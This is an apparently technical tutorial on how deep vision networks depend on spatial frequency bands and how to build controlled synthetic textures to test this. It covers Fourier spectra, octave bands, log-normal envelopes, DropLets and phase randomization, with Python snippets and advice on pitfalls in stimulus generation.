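# Which spatial frequencies deep vision networks rely on, and how to measure this with synthetic textures

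## Spatial frequency and what it means for a network to rely on a band

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern completes over a given distance. Gradual shading across a photograph has a low spatial frequency, and the weave of a jacket has a high one. Every digital image is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies, so an experimenter can alter its coarse structure and fine detail separately. Vision scientists have used this method to study human observers since the 1960s. More recently, they and computer scientists have applied it to deep vision networks, which are programs that learn from labelled photographs to name what an image contains. They want to know which frequencies a network's answers depend on.

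One cannot guess beforehand which band a network relies on, because coarse and fine content both hold enough information to tell classes apart. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes networks trained and tested on heavily filtered versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which most of the networks discussed here were trained. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only the coarsest content was left and the images were globs of colour, and it reached 50% when only the finest detail was left and people could make out almost nothing. A network trained on ordinary photographs could use either kind of content, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not show which it used.

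### From pixels to gratings

The unit of the decomposition is the sinusoidal grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. In an image N pixels wide and high, a grating has at pixel (x, y) the brightness

A cos(2π(ux + vy)/N + φ).

Here u and v count the cycles across the width and the height. They determine the grating's frequency, f = √(u² + v²), and its orientation, which is the direction of the vector (u, v). The amplitude A is how strongly the stripes stand out, and the phase φ sets where their peaks fall. The discrete Fourier transform finds A and φ for every pair (u, v), and summing all the gratings restores the image exactly. The pair (0, 0) gives only the mean brightness, and most analyses drop it.

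A cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. An image 224 pixels wide, the usual input size, can therefore carry at most 112 cycles per image (cpi) along one axis. Diagonal gratings can reach about 158 cpi, but above 112 cpi the image can't carry every orientation. The count has to refer to the network's input, not the original file. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard routine of resizing each photograph to 256 pixels and cutting out the central 224. A pattern with 32 cycles across the resized image has only 28 after the cut.

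Frequencies are easiest to handle in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. The bands from 28 to 56 cpi and from 56 to 112 cpi are each one octave wide, although the higher band contains about four times as many gratings.

Squaring the amplitudes gives the power spectrum, which says how much contrast energy the image has at each (u, v) and ignores phase. To turn this two-dimensional map into a curve, one sums or averages the power over all orientations at each frequency. The recipe of Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, is typical. They convert the image to grey, fade it out towards its borders so that the frame does not add edges of its own, take the Fourier transform and divide the frequency plane into 12 rings, each wider than the one inside it by the same factor. The energy of ring k is then

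E_k = (power inside ring k) / (power in the whole spectrum without the mean).

The power spectrum leaves out phase. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that phase, rather than amplitude, carries most of the information about edges, boundaries and the positions of objects. Shifting an image sideways, with the pixels that leave on the right re-entering on the left, changes the phases but keeps every amplitude the same. Scrambling a photograph's phases produces a cloudy texture with the same power spectrum but none of the photograph's objects.

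The common shorthand that low frequencies mean shape and high frequencies mean texture is only roughly right, again because of phase. A sharp outline contains gratings of all frequencies with their peaks lined up along it, so blurring an image damages outlines too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured this on 800 photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The same Gaussian blur reduced their texture and shape scores to 0.35 and 0.66 of their original values, respectively.

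### The spectrum of natural photographs

Photographs of everyday scenes have similar power spectra. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found that, in random patches from a standard collection, power fell roughly as 1/f² over more than a tenfold range of frequencies, so amplitude fell roughly as 1/f. The exponent varies somewhat. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for amplitude, with a peak at 1.2. The exponents for power are twice these. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts Ruderman's analysis of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream, where the exponent for power was 2 − η with η = 0.19. When Ruderman reduced every pixel to black or white, η rose only to 0.20. The usual explanation, repeated in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), is that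 a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

Authors do not always distinguish amplitude from power. Kitessa and Zhao, for example, describe a 1/f power spectrum, but in the measurements above, amplitude falls as 1/f.

Going up one octave quadruples the number of gratings and, under a 1/f² law, quarters the power of each, so every octave holds the same energy. (With an exponent of 2.4, each octave holds about three quarters of the energy of the one below.) White noise has equal power at every grating, so its energy quadruples with each octave. It therefore masks a photograph's fine detail at much lower strengths than it masks the coarse structure, and failure under white noise does not by itself show that a network depends especially on fine detail.

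### Cycles per image and cycles per degree

A network receives a grid of numbers and has no viewing distance, so cycles per image is a suitable unit. Human sensitivity depends on how large a pattern appears to the eye, so vision scientists state it in cycles per degree of visual angle. Cycles per degree equal cycles per image divided by the image's width in degrees.

Subramanian and colleagues found that added noise most disrupts human object recognition in the band from 28 to 56 cpi. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with people on a benchmark whose human observers viewed images 3 degrees wide. At that width, the band runs from 28/3 ≈ 9.3 to 56/3 ≈ 18.7 cycles per degree. At half the viewing distance, the image spans about 6 degrees, so the same band runs from about 4.7 to 9.3 cycles per degree.

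According to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), human contrast sensitivity peaks at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree. It falls off at higher frequencies, which is why the small print on a billboard disappears as one walks away from it. The peak lies at 12 to 18 cycles per image (cpi) in an image 3 degrees wide and at 24 to 36 cpi in one 6 degrees wide. Whether a network responds to detail that people miss can therefore depend on how far the people sat from the screen. Subramanian and colleagues recruited their 14 observers online, and each used their own screen, so the 3-degree width is an example for the conversion and not a measurement of what those observers saw. Wolff and colleagues point out that brief presentations, such as the 200 milliseconds in their benchmark, also shift human sensitivity towards lower frequencies.

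### The networks and how people test them

Most of the experiments concern two families of network. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, with the same weights at every position, and feeds the resulting maps into further layers of filters. ResNet-50 is the standard example. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and mixes information between all the tokens in each layer. An additional CLS token combines information from the whole image for the final prediction.

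Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced a test that influenced much of the later work. When they put elephant skin texture on a photograph of a cat, ResNet-50 classified the image as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape in such images. Scores from different papers are not fully comparable. Wolff and colleagues discard answers that match neither the shape nor the texture and report a human score of 0.96, whereas Subramanian and colleagues describe shape bias as a fraction of all the images and report 0.99.

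An adversarial attack is a small change to an image, computed to make a network fail. For a network f, an image x and its correct class y, an algorithm searches for the change τ that maximizes the error ℓ(f(x + τ), y) while the size of τ stays below a limit ε. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, show an example with ε = 3/255 of the brightness range, a change that people can hardly see. Adversarial training adds such images, with their correct labels, to the training data so that the network learns to resist these attacks.

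Distribution shift is a broader problem that covers any difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on, such as a new camera, fog, or drawings in place of photographs. The benchmark in Wolff and colleagues simulates it with silhouettes, sketches, and 12 kinds of distortion, including noise and inverted colours.

### Three meanings of reliance

People use "the network relies on this band" to mean that information about the band is present inside the network, that removing the band lowers accuracy, or that disturbing the band changes the output. One of these can be true when the other two are false.

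Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, +1 and −1, and each image is described by three numbers: l for its low band, m for its middle band and h for its high band. In the training photographs, l equals the class, m varies with the weather and is unrelated to the class, and h is always 0 because the camera was slightly out of focus. The network copies all three numbers into its inner layer and answers with the sign of l + 5h. The 5 is left over from the initial random weights. Training never corrected it because h was always 0, so the weight never affected an answer.

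| Band | Can one read it from the inner layer? | Accuracy after removing it | Smallest push that flips an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (l) | Yes | 50%, a coin toss | Just over 1 |
| Middle (m) | Yes | 100% | None is large enough |
| High (h) | It never varies, so there is nothing to read | 100% | Just over 0.2 |

Measuring only the information in each band would rank the middle band equal to the low band, even though the network doesn't use the middle band in any of its answers. Filtering alone would suggest that the high band is irrelevant, but a perturbation there can reverse the network's decision at a fifth of the size it tolerates in the low band.

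Real networks show milder versions of each gap. To test whether a network contains information about a property of the image, researchers fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the property from the network's internal activity. Kitessa and Zhao fitted one for each of their 12 bands to CLIP and DINOv2, two families of vision transformer. In the middle layers, the predicted and true band energies correlated at 0.71 to 0.76 on average. These layers therefore contain information about the whole spectrum, but they rightly call their analysis observational. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. In its last layers, a probe predicted the count from the objects' tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the network's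 answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing the tokens changed the answer.

The same caution applies to shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) recovered the shape class of images with conflicting shape and texture from a late layer of ResNet-50 with 66.2% accuracy, even though the network's decisions mostly followed texture. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers deleted the information a probe had found and observed the effect on behaviour. The probe's success did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered.

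Removing a band comes closer to what most people mean by reliance. This involves multiplying the image's Fourier transform by a mask that is 0 in that band, transforming back, and measuring accuracy again. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), removing the high frequencies lowered the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network by about 7% and that of a network trained to favour low frequencies by about 1%. Different removals are hard to compare because the drop in accuracy depends on both how much the network relies on the band and how much class information the removal destroys.

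Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected that shuffling may damage images more than smoothing does. They measured the damage separately as 1 − J/J₀, where J is the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within classes after the operation, and J₀ is the same ratio for clean images. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from a distortion of shape.

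That reverses the conclusion, but the evidence is imperfect because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, and they computed J from hand-designed features that may not match what a network can use. Their objection still holds, and it applies to frequency bands as much as to shape and texture.

The remaining test is to disturb the image. One can add noise to a single band, as in critical band masking, or let an attack algorithm choose a change of limited size and see at which frequencies that change is concentrated, as Shao and colleagues do. A filter can remove only the energy that the image has in a band, whereas an experimenter can add any amount of noise. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues controlled for this by matching the two operations for pixel error. Noise still hurt their models more, though the largest losses fell at the same frequencies under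 both. Subramanian and colleagues note that filtering and masking also give different results in human observers.

A network is best said to rely on a band only when its output depends on that band. The band's presence alone is not enough, and anyone who reports a result needs to say whether they removed the band or disturbed it.

### Why use synthetic textures

Photographs make all of these tests harder to interpret because their frequency content is tied to the objects and backgrounds they show. If a training set shows birds against smooth sky and dogs on grass, the dog pictures have more energy at high frequencies, and a filter that removes those frequencies removes both fur and grass. If accuracy then drops, the network may have relied on the fur, the grass, or just the amount of fine detail. The last of these would be a frequency shortcut. Images built from photographs have the same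 problem. Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" in the cat-and-elephant kind of image includes colour and pieces of outline, and covers the background as well as the object.

Researchers set the properties of a synthetic texture, so they can change one and hold the others fixed. For example, they can move its energy from 20 to 40 cpi without changing its contrast, mean brightness or orientation. Any consistent change in a model's response must then come from the change in frequency. Researchers can also generate as many samples as the statistics require. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did this with filtered noise at 160 contrast levels, making 25 independent samples for each combination of frequency and contrast.

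Filtered noise allows this control but lacks the spatial correlations of natural images, and Hernández-Cámara and colleagues cite evidence that both brains and artificial networks respond differently to noise than to natural images. A patch of noise also doesn't belong to any ImageNet class, so there is no correct answer for scoring a classifier. An experimenter has to measure how the network's response changes, or overlay the texture on a photograph and count the errors.

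## Making random textures with a chosen spectrum

A random-phase texture is noise with a chosen amount of energy at each spatial frequency and orientation. Depending on where the energy lies, it can look like cloud, sand or brushed metal, but it never contains an object or an outline. A function called the spectral envelope sets the energy, and a few parameters can define it.

Vision scientists have a standard family of such textures, called Motion Clouds. Sanz Leon, Vanzetta, Masson and Perrinet introduced it in 2012 to study how people and animals see motion (Meso, Vacher and colleagues, 2025, *DynTex*). A network that classifies photographs takes still images, so we can leave out the time dimension, which makes the procedure for making the textures short.

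### The algorithm

1. Fix the grid at the size of the network's input, here 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Draw white noise, which means an independent random number from a normal distribution for every pixel.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the noise. It has one coefficient for each pair (u, v), and all the coefficients have the same expected power.
4. Multiply each coefficient by the square root of the power that the envelope assigns to it. Set the coefficient at (0, 0) to zero, so that the texture has no mean of its own.
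5. Invert the transform.
6. Scale the result to the chosen contrast and add the chosen mean, usually mid-grey. Contrast here means RMS contrast, the standard deviation (SD) of the pixel values on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.
7. Count the pixels that fall below 0 or above 1.

In Python, with `envelope` standing for any of the formulas below:

```
k = np.fft.fftfreq(224, d=1/224)        # cycles per image
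u, v = np.meshgrid(k, k)
P = envelope(np.hypot(u, v), np.arctan2(v, u))
P[0, 0] = 0
noise = np.random.standard_normal((224, 224))
z = np.fft.ifft2(np.fft.fft2(noise) * np.sqrt(P)).real
image = 0.5 + z * target_sd / z.std()
clipped = np.mean((image < 0) | (image > 1))
```

The square root in step 4 is easy to leave out. Perrinet (2016), in *Biologically-inspired characterization of sparseness in natural images*, multiplies the transform of the noise by the function that the text calls the power spectrum, without taking its square root. This makes no difference for a band that is 1 inside and 0 outside, but it narrows a smooth band from one octave to 0.71 octaves and turns a 1/f² power spectrum into 1/f⁴.

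The inverse transform should be real apart from rounding error. A sizeable imaginary part means that the envelope has different values at (u, v) and (−u, −v), which describe the same grating. (With an oriented envelope, the row and column at −112 break this symmetry slightly, and it is cleanest to set them to zero.)

Step 7 is needed because a Gaussian texture always has some extreme pixels. With a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.10, practically none fall outside the range 0 to 1. At an SD of 0.15, about 43 of the 50,176 pixels do, and at 0.25, about 4.6% do. Clipping them flattens the peaks, which lowers the contrast and adds some energy at frequencies that the envelope excluded. Subramanian and colleagues cut the contrast of their photographs to 20% before adding noise to avoid clipping, since clipped noise is no longer Gaussian. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency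 Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, instead clipped all values beyond two SDs, on average 4% of the pixels, and then divided by the SD again to restore the contrast.

Before rescaling, the samples differ slightly in contrast because the noise energy in the band varies. If the band contains K coefficients, the pixel variance fluctuates between samples by a fraction of about √(2/K), which is 2% for an octave around 28 cpi and 9% for an octave around 7 cpi. The code above removes these fluctuations by scaling each sample separately, whereas a single scaling factor for the whole set would keep them. Experimenters should report which method they used.

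### The usual envelopes

Most envelopes are a product of two functions, P(f, θ) = R(f) · O(θ), where f is the frequency in cpi and θ the orientation. For the radial part R, the most common choice in this literature is a log-normal band. Vacher, Meso and colleagues (2015), in *Biologically Inspired Dynamic Textures for Probing Motion Perception*, derive it for moving textures, and summing their formula over all temporal frequencies gives the version for still images:

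R(f) = f⁻² · exp(−[ln(f/f₀)]² / 2s²), with s = B · √(ln 2 / 8) ≈ 0.294 B.

Here f₀ is the centre frequency and B is the full width at half height, in octaves. The factor f⁻² compensates for the growing number of gratings at higher frequencies, so the energy per octave forms a symmetrical bell around f₀.

The "centre" of a band depends on which quantity is measured. In a one-octave log-normal band with f₀ = 28 cpi, the energy per octave peaks at 28 cpi, the energy per cpi at 25.7, and the power of the individual coefficients at 23.5. Vacher and colleagues prefer to specify the peak of the energy per cpi. Leaving out the factor f⁻² moves the peak of the energy per octave up to 33 cpi. Two laboratories can therefore both report "28 cpi, one octave" and use visibly different textures. The band also has tails, with about 24% of its energy outside the octave from 19.8 to 39.6 cpi.

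For orientation, Vacher and colleagues use a von Mises function, the counterpart of a bell curve on a circle:

O(θ) = exp(cos 2(θ − θ₀) / 4σ²).

The cosine has a factor of 2 inside it because a grating looks the same after half a turn. For narrow bands, σ is the standard deviation of the orientations in radians. For large σ, the function is flat, so the texture has no preferred direction. The angle θ is the direction perpendicular to the stripes, so θ₀ = 0 produces vertical stripes.

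They justify the two laws by the geometry of viewing. Moving towards a surface multiplies its scale, so variation in scale is naturally symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, and tilting the head slightly adds a random angle to the surface's orientation in the image. Neither reason applies to a network, but the log-normal band is still convenient because it has a constant width in octaves.

A power law, R(f) = f^(−α), has no centre frequency. White noise has α = 0, and photographs have an α of roughly 2. At that value, a few coefficients at the lowest frequencies hold a large share of the energy, so individual samples differ a lot.

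The sharp one-octave band is 1 for f₀/√2 ≤ f < √2 f₀ and 0 elsewhere. A compromise between the sharp band and a smooth bell is the Butterworth filter, for which *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* gives the formulas in cycles per image. The band-pass version multiplies a low-pass and a high-pass filter:

G(f) = 1 / (1 + (f/f_hi)²ⁿ) · 1 / (1 + (f_lo/f)²ⁿ).

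G acts on the amplitude, so R = G². The order n sets how steep the flanks are and needs to be fairly high for a band as narrow as an octave. With n = 2, the filter passes only 64% of the amplitude at the centre of the octave and 47% at its edges, compared with 97% and 50% for n = 6.

### Why filtered noise equals a sum of Gabor patches

Multiplying the Fourier transform by a fixed function and inverting the result makes each pixel a weighted sum of the original random numbers. Sums of normally distributed numbers are normally distributed, so the texture is a Gaussian field. The weights depend only on each number's distance and direction from the pixel, so the texture is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same everywhere. The mean and power spectrum of a stationary Gaussian field determine all its other statistics, so a few envelope parameters describe it completely.

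Vacher and colleagues arrive at the same field by scattering small patterns over the image. In the still case, their sum is

I(x) = (1/√λ) · Σₚ g(zₚ R(−θₚ)(x − xₚ)).

Each term is a copy of the pattern g, moved to a random position xₚ, zoomed by a random factor zₚ and rotated by a random angle θₚ. The positions are independent of one another, and λ is their average number per unit of area. For g they choose a Gabor patch, a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped window, because neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to such patterns. As λ grows, more and more patches overlap at every pixel, and by the same logic as the central limit theorem the sum approaches a stationary Gaussian field. The distribution of the zooms becomes the radial part of its envelope and the distribution of the rotations becomes the orientation part. (The formulas above hold exactly when the window is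 very wide, so that each patch is practically a full grating.)

Under this equivalence, increasing B mixes patches of a wider range of sizes, and increasing σ mixes a wider range of directions. The patches simply add together, whereas objects in a photograph hide one another, and Vacher and colleagues acknowledge that their model contains no occlusion or edges. A network unit that responds to contours may therefore respond weakly to every random-phase texture, whatever its frequency. Structured textures, which the next section covers, restore some of the missing regularities.

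### DropLets, the sparse variant

The sum of patches approaches a Gaussian field only if the patches overlap densely. Perrinet's DropLets variant deliberately keeps them sparse. It replaces the white noise of step 2 with an image that is zero except at a few random pixels, which have random values. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the computing time does not depend on the number of patches, and the experimenter knows where each one lies. Perrinet used a round patch with a bright centre and a dark ring, and the result looks like raindrops on water.

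The added parameter is the sparseness ε, the share of pixels with a non-zero value. Perrinet varied it from 1, which is ordinary filtered noise, down to 5 × 10⁻⁶. A 224 × 224 image has about 50 drops at ε = 0.001. At the lowest value, there would be about one drop for every four images of that size, so experiments with ε that low need larger images.

The motivation came from an analysis of 600 natural images, which Perrinet decomposed into edge-like patches. On average, 2,048 patches captured more than 95% of the energy of a 256 × 256 image. Patch strengths followed a log-normal distribution whose width varied between images, which ranged from dense textures to scenes with a few strong edges. Perrinet also describes retinal recordings in which ganglion cells responded differently to different levels of sparseness.

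Dense and sparse textures are useful for testing a network because they can have the same average power spectrum. If a unit responds differently to them, energy in the band cannot be the whole explanation. A single sparse image has an irregular spectrum because its few drops interfere with one another, so only averages over many samples are comparable. Sparse textures also clip at much lower contrasts than dense noise, because at a fixed SD their few drops have to be very bright or very dark.

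### Copying the envelope from a photograph

An experimenter can also take the envelope from an existing image. In *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) compute the Fourier transform of a photograph, add a random angle between −π and π to the phase of every coefficient, and invert the transform. The angles at (u, v) and (−u, −v) must be opposite to keep the image real-valued. The amplitudes don't change, so each sample has exactly the spectrum of the original, whereas filtered white noise has it only on average. For a colour image, the experimenter must add the same random angles to the red, green and blue channels, or the texture will contain colours that the original lacks.

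Photographs cause a problem that synthetic noise does not, because the discrete Fourier transform treats the right edge of the image as if it continued at the left edge and counts the jump between them as image content. Randomizing the phases then spreads this jump over the whole texture as strong horizontal and vertical waves. Galerne and colleagues remove the jump first by replacing the photograph with its periodic component, an image that keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels but joins smoothly at the borders.

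Their examples show which surfaces are already close to random-phase textures. Pebbles, wet sand, many fabrics and plain wood look much the same after their phases are randomized. Brick walls, cracked bark, wood with knots, and surfaces whose main direction varies from place to place change noticeably. The result also depends on viewing distance, since roof tiles seen from afar keep their appearance while the same kind of tiles seen close up lose their recognizable structure.

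### Ready-made software

The original Motion Clouds library, written in Python, produces films. *Static Motion Clouds* (2016) gets a still image from it either by setting both the mean speed and the spread of speeds to zero, so that all frames are identical, or by generating a film with a single frame. Its example is a set of six textures that differ only in orientation bandwidth, which ranges from 45 degrees down to 5.6. *motion clouds*, a MATLAB version, takes frequency in cycles per pixel, which is the number of cycles per image (cpi) divided by the image width in pixels. On a 224-pixel grid, 28 cpi is 28/224 = 0.125 cycles per pixel.

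The DynTex toolbox of Meso and colleagues is available in both languages, and its main improvement is speed. The older method computes a whole film with one three-dimensional Fourier transform, which takes several seconds for 256 frames of 256 × 256 pixels and minutes for 512 frames of 512 × 512. DynTex computes each frame from the previous two frames and fresh noise. This took less than 10 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary graphics card, even at 512 × 512, and the same computer's main processor was 13 to 19 times slower.

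Still images don't need this speed, because a single two-dimensional transform is enough. DynTex's interface is still useful for them. It has sliders for frequency, orientation and their bandwidths, shows the texture as they change, and can display its Fourier spectrum. DynTex also expresses bandwidth in octaves and contrast as the SD of the pixel values, which makes settings easier to report and repeat.

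The defaults suit human observers in front of a screen, so anyone feeding its output to a network should check them first. Frequency is in cycles per degree, and orientations spread by only 10 degrees around vertical. The image is 256 pixels wide, so cropping it to the network's input size lowers the number of cycles per image. Successive frames of a film also resemble each other, and their coarse components stay similar the longest, so the frames are not independent samples. It is safer to start a new film for each texture and discard the opening frames until the process has settled, which takes 87 frames at the default settings.

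### Octave bands on a 224 × 224 grid

Suppose an experimenter compares a network's responses to fine and coarse textures using sharp one-octave bands centred on 28 and 7 cpi. The upper band runs from 19.8 to 39.6 cpi. It forms a ring in the (u, v) plane with an area of π(39.6² − 19.8²) ≈ 3,695, so it contains about that many of the 50,176 coefficients. The lower band, from 4.9 to 9.9 cpi, contains about 231.

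White noise with unit variance spreads its energy evenly over all coefficients, so the upper band keeps 3,695/50,176 = 7.4% of the variance after filtering, and the texture has an SD of √0.074 ≈ 0.27. The lower band keeps 0.46%, which gives an SD of about 0.07. Without rescaling, the coarse texture has a quarter of the contrast of the fine one. To bring both to an SD of 0.10, the experimenter multiplies the fine texture by 0.37 and the coarse one by 1.47. This makes the contrasts equal, but each coefficient in the lower band then has 16 times as much power as each coefficient in the upper band.

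The same arithmetic for a wider set of bands gives this table:

| Centre (cpi) | Edges (cpi) | Coefficients | SD after filtering unit-variance noise | Power per coefficient at equal contrast (28 cpi = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.9–9.9 | 231 | 0.07 | 16 |
| 14 | 9.9–19.8 | 924 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 28 | 19.8–39.6 | 3,695 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 56 | 39.6–79.2 | 14,778 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 112 | 79.2–158.4 | 30,472 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

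### Equal contrast or equal density

The experimenter thus has to choose whether to keep the texture's contrast (its total power) or its density (the power per coefficient) constant across bands. Perfetto and colleagues showed that this kind of choice can change the result, although they worked with filtered photographs and human observers. Twenty-one people saw scenes from six categories for 53 milliseconds. When the filtered images kept their natural contrast, people named 48.6% of the coarse (low-frequency) versions correctly and 17.3% of the fine (high-frequency) ones, which is about what guessing would give. After the experimenters equalised the contrast, the scores were 52.3% and 53.9%, so the apparent advantage of low frequencies had come from their higher contrast.

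For that reason, equal contrast is a sensible default for textures. Textures with equal SD also move a photograph the same distance from the original when added to it, measured as the root of the summed squared pixel changes. And equal-contrast noise, unlike white noise, has about the same strength relative to a photograph in every octave.

Equal density is better for someone who wants the bands to add up to white noise, or who suspects that the units under test respond to a fixed range of cpi rather than a fixed range of octaves. For example, a unit that responds to frequencies within 2 cpi of its preferred frequency and orientations within 10 degrees of its preferred orientation collects more energy from the coarse texture than from the fine one at equal contrast, because the coarse texture is denser. A unit that is an octave wide collects the same from both. The bandwidth is rarely known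 beforehand, so it is worth measuring before interpreting a difference between bands.

In an experiment that varies the noise strength until recognition fails, the choice between contrast and density as the unit affects where sensitivity peaks, even though one can convert between the units afterwards. Suppose sensitivity, the reciprocal of the noise SD at which recognition fails, is a bell curve on an octave axis with a full width of B octaves. Switching from contrast to density multiplies sensitivity by a factor that doubles with each octave, which shifts the peak up by B²/8 octaves. The shift is an eighth of an octave for a curve one octave wide, which hardly matters, but more than a full octave for a curve three octaves wide. A comparison of a narrow human curve with a broad network curve can therefore come out differently in the two units.

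Subramanian and colleagues held the power constant across the bands of their masking test, so their results are in units of contrast. One should also state whether the SD was measured before or after filtering, because noise with an SD of 0.16 before filtering has an SD of only 0.011 once filtered to the octave around 7 cpi.

RMS contrast is a better measure here than Michelson contrast, which is the difference between the brightest and darkest pixel values divided by their sum. Meso and colleagues have used both. A coarse texture has fewer independent light and dark patches than a fine one, so at the same SD its extremes tend to lie closer to the mean. Scaling both textures to the same extremes therefore tends to give the coarse one a higher SD.

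### Common errors and how to recognise them

Most mistakes in stimulus generation show up in the power spectrum and standard deviation of the array that enters the network's first layer, averaged over about a hundred samples. Measuring the image file or the array before preprocessing is not a substitute.

A frequency band with sharp edges causes ringing because it corresponds to a spatial pattern whose ripples fade slowly, as distance to the power −3/2. The ripples from a smooth-edged band vanish after a few cycles. In a photograph, the ringing appears as ripples parallel to every outline. A random texture has no outlines, so the ringing is harder to see, but the texture's correlation with a shifted copy of itself keeps oscillating even at large shifts.

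Perfetto and colleagues tested how much the shape of the filter matters, again using filtered photographs of equal contrast. With a sharp filter, 18 people recognised the coarse images better than the fine ones. With a Gaussian filter the result reversed, and with Butterworth filters of order 2 or 6 there was no difference. The Gaussian high-pass filter visibly left some coarse content in the "fine" images, which probably explains why people recognised them better. Smoothing the edges of a band reduces ringing but increases leakage into other bands. A sharp band or a Butterworth filter of order 6 is therefore preferable when neighbouring bands must not overlap, as in a masking experiment. If the texture itself is the stimulus, a log-normal band does little harm, provided the report gives its width.

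The pixel grid contains only part of the top octave, which runs from 79.2 to 158.4 cpi. The full ring would have about 59,100 coefficients, more than the whole grid, but only 30,472 of them exist. Above 112 cpi only oblique gratings remain, and they make up about a third of the band's existing coefficients. They put energy in the four corners of the spectrum and give the texture a diagonal weave. If a network responds unusually to this band, the cause may be orientation rather than frequency. The highest complete octave on this grid runs from 56 to 112 cpi, centred at 79 cpi.

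At low frequencies, the frequency grid becomes too coarse. Vacher and colleagues warn of artefacts when a band is about as narrow as the grid spacing. An octave centred on 1.75 cpi contains 16 coefficients, which come in mirrored pairs, so the texture is a sum of eight gratings. Samples from such a band look very different from one another, so many are needed to draw conclusions about it.

Resizing shifts frequencies and can create false ones. The standard routine of resizing to 256 pixels and cropping to 224 turns a finished 224-pixel texture of 28 cycles per image (cpi) into one of 24.5. Shrinking is worse because the smaller image may be unable to hold the highest frequencies, as when a 512-pixel texture with a component at 150 cpi is reduced to 256 pixels. Unless the software smooths the image first, the component reappears at 256 − 150 = 106 cpi, and at about 93 cpi after the crop. This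 aliasing shows up as a peak in the spectrum where the envelope has none. With smoothing, the component disappears and the contrast drops. Bypassing the resizing avoids these problems. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, the researchers followed the safe order for photographs, resizing them to 224 × 224 pixels before filtering them. Subramanian and colleagues likewise added their noise after resizing and cropping.

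The last step before the first layer is usually channel normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed SD. The usual ImageNet constants for red, green and blue are means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and SDs of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. With these constants, a grey texture with an SD of 0.10 enters the network with an SD of about 0.44. Its mean of 0.5 in all three channels becomes 0.07, 0.20 and 0.42, so mid-grey is not a neutral input. Networks trained with other constants receive a different contrast from the same file.

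It is better to keep each network's own normalisation, specify contrast in pixel values before that step, and report the normalisation constants. When Subramanian and colleagues left normalisation out, only 20 of their 76 networks classified more than half of the low-contrast photographs correctly, even without noise. Some pipelines instead divide each image by its own SD, which undoes any contrast setting. The sign of this is that a network's response to a texture is the same at every contrast.

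## Making textures that share a spectrum but differ in structure

A network unit that doesn't respond to random-phase textures in the octave around 28 cpi may be insensitive to that band, or it may respond only when the band contains edges or repeated elements. Random-phase textures contain neither, so changing their spectral envelope can't show which explanation is correct.

Two images with equal power spectra, one a structured texture and the other noise, can show whether a network's response depends on phase structure or only on the energy in a frequency band. The images differ only in phase, so any consistent difference in the network's response must come from phase. If the responses are the same, the energy in the band is probably enough to explain both.

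### Making the matched noise

The noise half of the pair comes from the phase randomization of Galerne and colleagues, applied to the structured texture. For a grey image:

```
F = np.fft.fft2(texture)
W = np.fft.fft2(np.random.standard_normal(texture.shape))
phase = W / np.abs(W)
phase[0, 0] = 1                         # keeps the mean
noise = np.fft.ifft2(F * phase).real
```

Scrambling the structured texture is better than scrambling the photograph it imitates, because most synthesis methods reproduce the photograph's spectrum only approximately. If the texture does not join smoothly at its borders, its periodic component should replace it in both the structured and scrambled versions so that their spectra match.

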